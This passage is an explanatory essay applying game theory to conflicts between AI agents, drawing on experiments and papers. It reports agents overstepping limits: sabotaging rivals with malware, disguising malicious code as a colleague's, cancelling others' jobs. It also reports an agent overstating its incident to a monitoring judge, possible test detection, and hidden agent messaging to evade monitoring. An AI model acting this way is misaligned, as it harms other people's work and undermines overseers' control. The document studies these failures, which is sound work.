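Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, ask who can impose such controls. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share a system under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A company can make every agent on its own server sign its work, but it cannot make strangers' agents do so. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the remaining gaps. They base their framework on existing research and do not test a register or an identifier.

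Telling an agent that another agent is present can also start a fight. In the earlier example where half of all agents were hostile, a peaceful agent held back if it thought it might well be alone, but attacked if it was sure that another agent was present. A register that revealed the other agent's presence without reliable information about its goals would therefore lead the peaceful agent to attack.

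### When talk is enough

The simplest way to learn another agent's goals is to ask. This seems to have worked for the Claude agents that made truces, but they didn't want to harm each other. A hostile agent also has reason to call itself peaceful, because it wants its opponent to hold back. If hostile and peaceful agents give the same answer, asking doesn't reveal which is which.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found that talk can stop mutual fear from escalating in their arms-race game, even though messages don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to anything. Their solution relies on moderately aggressive players, because the most aggressive ones won't admit what they are when an admission would provoke an attack.

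Take the example in which everyone attacks: costs run evenly from 0 to 8, attacking a passive opponent gains 0.4, and being passive under attack loses 10. Now let both players announce "dove" or "hawk" at the same moment, before they choose. With these numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's conditions give the following equilibrium:

| Cost of attacking | Share of players | Announces | Holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
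| Below 1.52 | 19% | Dove | Never |
| 1.52 to 2.87 | 17% | Hawk | If the other also says hawk |
| Above 2.87 | 64% | Dove | If the other also says dove |

Players in the middle care most about knowing what the other will do. If both say hawk, they can safely leave each other alone, because a hostile player would have said dove. If one says hawk and the other says dove, they always fight, but neither is taken by surprise. A player whose cost of fighting is 2 loses 1.66 on average by saying hawk. It would lose 2.24 by saying dove and trusting other doves, because some of them are lying. A player whose cost is 5 would lose more by saying hawk, so it says dove and takes that risk.

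Fear had spread through these middle players, so once they announce themselves as hawks, the remaining doves are safe enough to trust. Both players now hold back in 44 percent of pairs, up from none. That share rises to 73 percent if attacking a passive opponent gains only 0.04, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that it approaches 100 percent as the gain approaches zero.

Players who pose as doves still do well. In 24 percent of pairs in the first example, one of them attacks a real dove. Baliga and Sjöström compare such players to Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's without intending to keep the agreement. It is also still an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the messages and attack, and talk cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma.

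### Reassurance that carries a risk

Talk also achieves nothing in the server game when 40 percent of agents are hostile and the rest are peaceful, with nobody in between. Hostile agents send whatever messages best persuade others to hold back, so at least 40 percent of the agents sending those messages are hostile. A peaceful agent holds back only if that share is at most one-third, so the messages don't persuade it.

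Charging agents a fee to send a peaceful message wouldn't help. If paying the fee convinced everyone, a peaceful agent would average 3.2 instead of 2, so it would pay up to 1.2. A hostile agent would average 3.8 instead of 2 by exploiting those who trusted it, so it would pay up to 1.8. Any fee high enough to deter hostile agents would deter peaceful ones too.

Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They should therefore signal by taking a risk that is worth taking only for a player that really wants to cooperate.

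Splitting the job into two stages creates such a risk. After the first stage, each agent sees what the other did, and peaceful agents hold back in the second stage only if neither side attacked in the first. A hostile agent can pose as peaceful at first, but it then misses the chance to exploit a peaceful opponent during that stage. If the other agent acts according to its type from the start, the average payoffs are:

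| Share of the job in stage one | Peaceful agent holds back | Peaceful agent attacks | Hostile agent poses as peaceful | Hostile agent attacks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.96 | 2.18 | 3.38 | 2.54 |
| 70% | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.82 | 3.26 |
| 90% | 2.48 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 3.62 |

The method works if the first stage is between about 56 and 86 percent of the job. At 70 percent, for example, peaceful agents hold back and hostile ones attack, so each learns what it is facing. Two peaceful agents, who would otherwise have fought, get 4 each. If the first stage is 30 percent of the job, a hostile agent does better by waiting, so restraint doesn't show that an agent is peaceful. At 90 percent, holding back is too risky for a peaceful agent. Because the first stage has to be more than half the job, a peaceful agent that meets a hostile one loses most of its work before it finds out that the other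 is hostile.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. International relations scholars have long disputed whether states can usually find a signal that is costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk.

### Proof between programs

Proving one's goals would be safer than relying on a signal. Agents that can prove something will often reveal it for that reason alone. If armies can prove their strength, the strongest will do so. Observers then lower their estimate of how strong the silent armies are, so the next strongest does better by proving its strength too, and so on until only the weakest has nothing to gain by doing so.

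*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how supplying the missing information can fail. A country could invite inspectors to confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point.

In the earlier bargaining example, fighting costs B either 0.1 or 0.4, and A doesn't know which. Suppose a low-cost B could prove its cost through an inspection, after which A would settle for an equal split. But the inspection would also let A make a sneak attack that costs B 0.2. B would end up with 0.3, less than the 0.4 it gets by fighting, so it refuses the inspection. If A could first commit to an equal split and no sneak attack, B would get 0.5 and agree. A would still get 0.9 from a high-cost B, so its average payoff would also rise, from 0.65 to 0.70.

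DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this idea. Each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices before deciding what to disclose and how to act. If all the devices match an agreed set, every player reveals its private facts and carries out the agreed plan. If one player submits a device outside that set, the others withhold their private facts from that player and punish it.

Their main theorem is that such devices can support any feasible outcome in which every type *t* of every player *j* gets an expected payoff *x<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) satisfying

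*x<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u<sub>j</sub>*(*a*, *τ*)].

Here *τ* is the other players' punishment and *a* is any action *j* could take in reply. The average is over the other players' types, which *j* doesn't know while they are punishing *j*. Each player must expect at least as much from following the plan as from breaking it and taking the punishment. The outcomes that qualify include every efficient one that meets this condition, where efficient means that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Private information then no longer has to cause a wasteful fight.

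The assumptions are strong. Nobody can fake a disclosure or back out of a commitment, all players start from the same odds, and all of them can see a common random signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 were transparent enough.

They also show how computer programs could act as the devices. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would punish a harmless program written slightly differently. Their programs instead simulate each other and cooperate if the others do. Two programs that kept simulating each other would never finish, so each sometimes cooperates without a full check, with a small probability *ε*. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most

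*ū* × (1/(1 − *ε*)² − 1),

where *ū* is the highest payoff in the game. If *ε* is 1 percent, that is about 2 percent of *ū*.

An agent would still have to show that the code it shares is the code it runs. Sharing the code might also reveal the agent's private information before the other side had committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak a secret. Developers might also have to cooperate, because agents trained separately may not understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the same worry about incompatible designs and adds that revealing source code may be impractical. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that the programs must also let others read the exact probabilities with which they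 choose between actions.

### A mediator who keeps secrets

Rivals who can't prove their claims to each other may still tell a third party the truth. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies two sides that can divide a prize or fight over it. Each side knows only its own strength.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, of which 0.7 would survive a war. Each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a war, a strong side takes the whole 0.7 from a weak one, and two equally matched sides get 0.35 each. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 0.525 from war, so it turns down an equal split, which would give it 0.5.

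Now each side reports its strength privately to a mediator, who cannot enforce anything. For these numbers, the mediator's best plan is:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong side (62.5% of the time) or an equal split (37.5%) |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split (50%) or quits, which leads to war (50%) |

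A strong side that receives an equal offer can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The chance that the opponent is weak is three in seven, which makes war worth exactly 0.5, the same as the offer, so it accepts. A weak side gains nothing by claiming to be strong. It would get more from a weak opponent but might end up at war with a strong one, and it averages about 0.44 whether or not it lies.

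Under this plan, war breaks out 12.5 percent of the time. If the two sides instead told each other their strength directly, a strong side would always know when its opponent was weak and would insist on 0.7. Weak sides would then be more tempted to exaggerate, and only a higher risk of war when both sides claimed to be strong could deter them. War would break out 20 percent of the time in the best equilibrium where both tell the truth.

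Hörner and colleagues prove that such a mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. But the mediator must keep the reports secret and be willing to end talks even when continuing them might prevent a war. They also note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for a mediator over direct talks when the private information was about the cost of war, as in Fearon's example, rather than the chance of winning.

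*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model with people and did not find the promised benefit. A computer mediator followed the best plan, and players were more honest with it than with each other, yet they made peace no more often. One reason is that the plan leaves strong players only just willing to accept an equal split. In the example above, if one weak side in ten claimed to be strong, a strong side offered an equal split could expect 0.503 from war. If every strong side then refused, war would break out about 47 percent of the time. The players refused less often than theory predicts, but often enough to cancel the benefit of mediation.

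AI agents did reach settlements in a simpler test, reported in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026). Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared diesel generators and batteries in a simulated power grid. One agent's objective was to cut costs by running the generators and drawing on the batteries, while the other's was to save fuel and charge the batteries. Neither had to reveal its objective. They negotiated directly, through a mediator agent, or through a formula that gave more weight to whichever agent had compromised more.

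Over 20 trials, all three methods led to similar settlements that used hardly any diesel power and a modest amount of battery power. The cost-cutting agent gave up diesel power, which mattered less to it, and got some of the battery power it wanted, so the result was not the midpoint between the two agents' demands. In one trial that Poudel and colleagues describe in detail, direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The formula had produced no agreement after ten rounds, so the system imposed a weighted average. The agents were told to balance their own aims against compromise and had no way to attack each other, so the test doesn't show that mediation would stop a turf war.

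### Messages that start fights

A third party can also use information to start a fight. In Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), an extremist knows A's cost of attacking and can send a public message before A and B choose whether to attack. Everyone knows the extremist wants A to attack and B to hold back.

A provocation makes B more likely to attack, so the extremist uses one only if it will change A's decision from holding back to attacking. That happens when A's cost of attacking is in a middle range, where A would hold back without a provocation but will attack out of fear after one. B therefore knows that A will attack after a provocation, and attacks too unless its own cost is very high, which justifies A's fear.

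A lack of provocation also does harm, because it lets B infer that A is not in the middle range. Many players in that range would have held back, so ruling them out gives B more reason to expect an attack.

In the arms-race example with costs from 0 to 12, both players hold back in 69 percent of pairs. Adding an extremist cuts this to 15 percent and leaves every type of A and B worse off. The extremist provokes in only 26 percent of cases, so much of the harm comes from what B infers when the extremist stays silent.

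Messages in the hawk-and-dove equilibrium separate out players who would have attacked, so the remaining players are easier to trust. The extremist's messages make the remaining players more frightening, because they separate out those who would have held back.

In another equilibrium, everyone ignores the extremist, but the two sides may be unable to reach it. Each side would urge the other to stay calm whatever it planned to do itself, so neither has much reason to listen. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of militants backed by Pakistan's intelligence agency who attacked India's parliament in December 2001. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

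Accurate information can do harm even when no extremist is involved. In Abbink's experiment, students attacked more when they could see who had fewer rockets. In Sorokin and Winter's model, giving a badly informed side a little more information about its own stake can make disaster more likely.

Information that prevents conflict between agents can also harm everyone else. If the firms in Green and Porter's cartel could have seen each other's output, they would not have needed price wars, and their customers would always have paid the high price. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices could help sellers fix prices just as they help rivals avoid a fight, because "efficient" refers only to the players' own payoffs. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may coordinate through hidden messages to evade monitoring, and that people may no longer be able to follow what agents communicate to each other.

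### What each remedy needs

A company that runs every agent on a server can read all their instructions, so it can keep the register and the log itself. But the entries have to be accurate, and some turf-war agents disguised their code as a rival's.

Agents from different companies need a shared channel before they can talk, and talking helps only if hostile agents are rare enough. A mediator needs honest reports, which depend on both sides trusting it to keep secrets. Conditional disclosure needs a way to verify what each agent reveals and which code it runs. Agents that meet as strangers on the open internet may have none of these. They can still take a risk to show good faith if each can see what the other has done and has enough left to lose in the next stage.

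## Missing information and misalignment as rival explanations

A register or a mediator can stop a fight between AI agents only if missing information keeps the fight going. Agents may also fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal, because their users want incompatible things, or because an agent has goals or dispositions that nobody intended. All four kinds of fight would look much the same on a shared server, with files vanishing and accounts getting locked.

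An experimenter can try to tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. If a fight has only one cause, the predictions are:

| Cause of the fight | Agents learn the facts | Agents take on exactly their users' goals | Agents can make binding deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Stops | Continues | May continue |
| Commitment problem | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Users whose aims conflict | Continues | Continues | Continues if the users prefer to fight |
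| Misaligned goals or dispositions | Continues | Stops | May continue |

If missing information is the cause, the agents already want what their users want, so giving them their users' goals would not end the fight, but other changes to their goals might. In the server game with 40 percent hostile agents, peaceful agents attacked each other. If peaceful agents cared as much about the other agent's payoff as about their own, mutual restraint between them would be an equilibrium again, because holding back would give the two agents a combined average of 6.8 and attacking would give them 3.4. So even if making agents kinder stops a fight, missing information may have caused it.

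In a commitment problem, the agents can know everything and still fight. Suppose A and B both need a server for the next ten days. If they fight today, A has a 70 percent chance of winning and each loses the equivalent of one day on the server, so fighting is worth six days to A and two to B. Both would prefer a deal that gives A seven days and B three. But B will get administrator rights tonight, and from tomorrow it would win 90 percent of fights. Fighting over the remaining nine days would then be worth 7.1 days to B, more than the deal gives it, so B would break the deal. If A waits, it can expect at most today plus 1.9 of the remaining days, which is less than the six days it expects from fighting today, so it attacks now.

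Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, mention a similar theory of the First World War, in which Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not credibly promise restraint. They also warn that agents able to make binding promises could make binding threats. Ransomware, for example, would work better if victims could be sure of getting their data back after paying.

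Users can want incompatible things without wanting a fight, and as Fearon argued, they can usually do better by settling. Their conflicting aims explain a fight only if they would still choose it knowing the facts, as two companies might if each wanted to drive the other out of a market. Such a fight would end only if the users changed their minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) sets these cases aside as a problem with the users and concentrates on fights that an agent's user would not have endorsed on reflection. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

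In a companion post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni call a fight costly if all the agents in it would have preferred another outcome. They point out that a fight can be bad for people without being costly for the agents. In that case, telling misaligned agents more about each other might only help them fight better. A harmful disposition can have the same effect as a harmful goal. Hammond and colleagues cite vengefulness and a bias towards seeing every interaction as zero-sum, and suggest developers could reduce both by changing how they train models.

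### Two cars and their passengers

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates losses caused by control failures from those caused by cooperation failures. In a delegation game, each user leaves every decision to one agent, and the agents have their own payoffs, separate from the users'. A control failure happens when an agent does not act as its own user would want. A cooperation failure happens when the agents do badly together, even if each serves its user faithfully.

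In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coast road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the coast road.

| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the coast road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If they took different roads, they would average 4. If each car's goal matches its passenger's, this loss of 1 is purely a cooperation failure. On regular trips, the cars could avoid it by taking turns on the motorway.

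Now suppose the first passenger would rather see the sea, and values the coast road at 6 and the motorway at 2, with the same penalties for congestion. (These numbers are invented.) If the first car still prefers the motorway, its passenger gets −1 and the other passenger gets 3, for an average of 1. If the car shared its passenger's preference, it would take the coast road and both passengers would get 6. The average loss of 5 is due entirely to misalignment, because neither car lacked any information in either case.

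Sourbut and colleagues prove a limit on how much the users can lose. If each agent's stakes are in proportion to its user's, the users' average loss, compared with the best average they could have had, is at most

(4*K*/*n*) Σ *m<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *IA<sub>i</sub>*) + *r*[(*w*<sub>0</sub> − *w<sub>ε</sub>*) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>)].

The sum measures misalignment. *IA<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if agent *i* has the same preferences as its user and 0 if it has the opposite ones, *m<sub>i</sub>* is how much that user has at stake, *n* is the number of users, and *K* depends on how one measures differences in preferences. The rest measures how well the agents play, and *r* converts their payoffs into their users'. *w*<sub>max</sub> is the best average payoff the agents could reach, *w*<sub>0</sub> is the worst in any Nash equilibrium, and *w<sub>ε</sub>* is the worst if they also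 make individual mistakes. *CC* is their collective capability, which is 0 if they do no better than that worst case and 1 if they cooperate as well as their individual mistakes allow. For two cars whose passengers both prefer the motorway, only the cooperation term remains, and it equals 1.

That term can be very large even when every agent is perfectly aligned. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual restraint might be worth 99 to each agent, attacking alone 100, mutual attack 1, and holding back alone 0. Two perfectly aligned and rational agents would both attack, and each would get 1 instead of 99. Hammond and colleagues likewise warn that aligned and capable agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous outcomes.

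The formula has no term for missing information. A car that takes a slow road because it lacks information about a closure loses as much as one that can't read a map, and both losses would presumably count as limited capability. So although the formula can separate misalignment from other causes of loss, it can't show whether the remaining loss comes from missing information or bad reasoning.

Even misalignment is hard to measure in practice. In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues found it easier to estimate alignment than capability, because judging capability requires knowing how much better the agents could have done. But they assumed that the researcher could see the agents' payoffs, and nobody has a list of payoffs for a language model. When a model attacks, it may want to win no matter what, or it may want peace and wrongly believe that its rival is hostile.

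### What the turf war shows about alignment

The turf-war experiment fits the missing-information explanation well, because nobody told the agents about each other, they mistook conflicting orders for hostility, and they often stopped once they understood. A pure commitment problem is a poor fit, because the losers of the tournaments kept their word. The users' orders were incompatible, but nothing suggests that the users wanted a fight.

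Different models behaved very differently in the same setup, which is the main evidence that missing information isn't the whole explanation. But the models may have the same values and still differ in their priors or in the conclusions they draw from the same evidence. For example, the earlier agent that had never considered that its rival might be innocent strongly suspected a saboteur only if it believed accidents were rare. If two models with identical goals disagreed about how often software breaks, that alone could lead one to choose war and the other peace.

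Hammond and colleagues demonstrated in a simple experiment how much assumptions can matter. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Both copies were supposed to clear a path. Together they failed to do so in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2.

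The reply works less well for the methods the agents used. A false belief about the rival explains why the agents thought they had to defend themselves, but not why they chose these methods. If someone really had been sabotaging an agent's work on a company's server, its user would probably want it to save its files and tell somebody, and might even approve of locking the intruder out. It is much harder to imagine a user who would want self-replicating malware on the company's own machine, or malicious code made to look like a colleague's.

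The agents may also have made a factual mistake about what their users wanted, by taking an order to convert the backend to mean that nothing else mattered. But at least one agent had some idea of the harm. The Mythos Preview agent that considered removing its rivals' access wrote that the rivals might be real colleagues.

A prior is also hard to distinguish from a disposition. A model that assumes every rival is an enemy has a bad prior, but it will bring that prior to every server it works on, so its developer could reasonably call the prior a bad disposition. Telling the model about its rivals' orders might stop one fight, but to prevent the next one, the developer would have to tell it again or change the model.

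Anthropic seems to favour this kind of explanation. In the conclusion to its account of these and other experiments, it says that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives, but that the models are not disposed to act on this knowledge without prompting.

Whether the sabotage counts as misalignment depends partly on the definition. Hammond et al. distinguish a thin sense of alignment, in which an agent follows its user's values, from a thick sense, in which it must also do good. Aiming malware at colleagues is misaligned in the thick sense whatever the user wanted. It is almost certainly misaligned in the thin sense too, unless the user cared only about the programming language. Anthropic, the developer, clearly didn't intend it either. "Misaligned" therefore seems a fair word for the behaviour, but calling it that doesn't establish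 how much of it came from the agents' goals and how much from their beliefs.

A more direct test would be to ask each model, before it acts, to estimate the probability that the others are hostile. If two models both estimated 30 percent and only one attacked, beliefs would be a poor explanation for the difference. However, the probability a model states may not be the one that drives its behaviour. To get around this, an experimenter could tell every agent the others' orders and check whether the differences between models disappeared.

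### Changing rewards and information separately

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) came closer to varying one factor at a time. Two agents running on the same model each prepared a software release on shared machines. A written record listed which release each agent was responsible for, but either agent could cancel the other's jobs.

Kanchi varied whether an agent was rewarded for its own result or for how far it beat the other agent, whether the prompt listed interference with the other release as a possible action, and whether the prompt stated what interference would achieve. The table shows how many of 52 episodes included interference when the prompt listed it.

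| Reward depends on | Effect stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

When the prompt didn't list interference, no agent interfered, although the tool for doing so was always available. The agents may not have thought of it. Information about what an agent could gain by interfering made things worse, even though no agent was in doubt about what the other wanted. In 88 percent of the cases, the agent's reasoning mentioned the reward or its position relative to the other agent, so these agents seem to have acted out of greed rather than fear.

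In a second setting, agents handled a queue of security incidents. When the prompt listed interference as an action and stated its effect, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in 9 of 10 episodes, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Kanchi reports no interference in 100 episodes for the two newer models combined, but the prompt didn't list the action in 20 of those episodes.

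The newer models had the same facts and reward. Sonnet 5.5 called sabotage a tempting shortcut but declined because it "would harm the other participant and isn't right". The models gave harm or fairness as a reason in about 88 percent of refusals and mentioned who was responsible for what in only 28 percent. Different beliefs about the rival can hardly explain these refusals, so models from one company can differ in disposition.

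The samples are small, however, and Opus 5.5 may have detected that it was in a test. In the main experiment, the agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes, so it may have seen no honest way to do well. Kanchi also used different models from those in the turf war and built the rivalry into the reward. The results make it more plausible that a difference in dispositions explains the turf war, but they don't show that it was the main explanation.

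### The value of asking

An agent that is unsure whether its rival is hostile can often ask. Suppose the chance of hostility is 30 percent. Retaliating against a peaceful rival or holding back against a hostile one lowers the agent's utility by 10, while asking a question that reliably reveals the rival's intent lowers it by 1.

| Choice | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Retaliate | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Hold back | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
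| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 |

An agent gains from asking a question only if it is uncertain about the answer. Uncertainty therefore can't explain why an agent fails to ask an easy question that would get a trustworthy answer.

More generally, if the rival is hostile with probability *p* and either mistake costs *L*, asking is the best choice when it costs less than

*L* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

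With the numbers above, asking is the better choice whenever *p* is between 10 and 90 percent. The agent that had never thought of an innocent rival was 84 percent sure of a saboteur after three incidents, so even it should have asked. After a fourth incident it was 96 percent sure, and by its own estimate it did better to retaliate at once. Ordinary doubt can't keep an agent from asking, but unawareness can, by making the agent too sure that its rival is a saboteur.

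An agent's goals also affect how much it gains by asking whether a rival is peaceful, because an agent that doesn't care about harming others has less to lose from attacking by mistake. Most of the loss of 10 from attacking a peaceful rival may be harm to other people's work. If an agent ignores that harm and counts the mistake as a loss of only 1, retaliating loses 0.7 on average and asking is no longer worthwhile.

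In the turf war, the agents shared a machine where they could leave each other files, and many of them eventually did. An agent that attacked first and wrote later either was almost certain that the others were hostile, didn't think to ask, or gave little weight to the harm it might do. Anthropic doesn't report how often each happened.

An agent can also ask its own user. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents that are trying to do what their users want can end up in a fight those users wouldn't endorse only if two things go wrong. First, an agent must lack a skill that cooperation requires or misunderstand its user's wishes. Second, consulting the user must fail to prevent the fight. An agent that sabotages its rivals for an hour without telling its user has skipped this consultation.

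Language models sometimes fail to request or share information even when they would lose nothing by doing so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each required several pieces of information held by other agents. A public directory showed which agent held each piece. The agents were supposed to maximise the group's revenue, and they lost nothing by sharing information.

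Yadav and colleagues investigated why groups did badly by having software handle half of the exchange. In one version, the software made every request and the agents only had to answer. In another, the software answered every request and the agents only had to ask and then complete their tasks. The scores are percentages of what perfect cooperation would achieve.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers |
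|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Agents running on o3 could evidently ask for information and use it, but often failed to share it. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but were bad at asking for information or finishing their tasks. Every group knew the others' goals and where to find what it needed. After reading 8,807 of the agents' private thoughts, Yadav and colleagues concluded that the weaker groups had often withheld information by choice.

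The two kinds of failure also responded to different remedies. Spelling out when to ask, answer and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble carrying out the task, while a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information. This supports the distinction, but the result for OpenAI's o3-mini is odd. It answered 95 percent of requests when agents made them, yet its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when software made the requests automatically. Perhaps it couldn't handle so many requests, in which case the low score doesn't show that it was unwilling to share. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

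### When the answer is no use

Asking is less useful if a hostile rival can lie. Suppose peaceful rivals always tell the truth and hostile ones claim to be peaceful a fraction *l* of the time. An agent that asks and believes the answer then loses 1 + 3*l* on average. Asking is better than holding back without asking only if hostile rivals lie less than two-thirds of the time. If they always lie, asking loses 4, so an agent that doesn't ask is behaving sensibly.

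Delay can do as much harm as lies. If the answer is reliable but a hostile rival can do damage worth *d* before it arrives, asking loses 1 + 0.3*d*, so asking is worthwhile only if *d* is below about 6.7. An agent can reduce *d* by backing up its files first, but if the rival could lock it out within seconds, it may have no time to ask. An agent also can't ask anyone if it has never considered that somebody else might be there.

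Sometimes an agent can check an answer against other sources. Anthropic tested this by having a model make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted informants. One of them lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted what honest informants had said. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. An agent on a company's server could check a rival's story against the company's records or ask an administrator, but one dealing with strangers on the open internet may have only the rival's word.

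### Causes that combine

A conflict can have more than one cause, and the causes can change over time. Hammond and colleagues describe a conflict that begins because one side knows something the other doesn't, escalates because each side keeps reacting to the other, and continues because neither trusts the other to keep an agreement. The turf war may have developed in much the same way, with missing information making the agents suspicious and their dispositions shaping how they responded. Once the agents had hidden malicious programs on the server, even an agent that fully understood the situation had reason to doubt a rival's promise to remove them.

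When causes combine like this, the fighting can't be divided into a percentage explained by each one. In Kanchi's experiment, the three models interfered in 118 of 156 episodes when the prompt listed the action, stated its effect and rewarded beating the other agent. Making the reward depend on an agent's own result cut this by 92 percent, to 9 episodes. Leaving out the stated effect instead cut it by 75 percent, to 29. The two reductions add up to more than 100 percent because most of the interference needed both the incentive and the information.

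How a group divides its work can also matter. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to help a bank make more money from loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, and it suggested financial health programmes instead. A team of agents using the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically.

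Missing information was part of the problem. In similar tests with software teams, each agent worked on its own piece and none kept track of the ethical goal. But in the consultancy teams, some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. With Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents was much smaller. A model that behaves well alone may therefore behave badly in a group, and how badly depends on the model.

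Sometimes the damage can be prevented without knowing its cause. In Kanchi's incident queue, software that blocked any action on another agent's incident cut the other agent's missed deadlines from 15 in 40 episodes to none with Sonnet 4.5, and from 14 to none with DeepSeek. A version that used a language model as the judge worked almost as well. But in one episode with that version, an agent overstated how serious its own incident was and took the slot the other agent needed, so the other agent missed its deadline.
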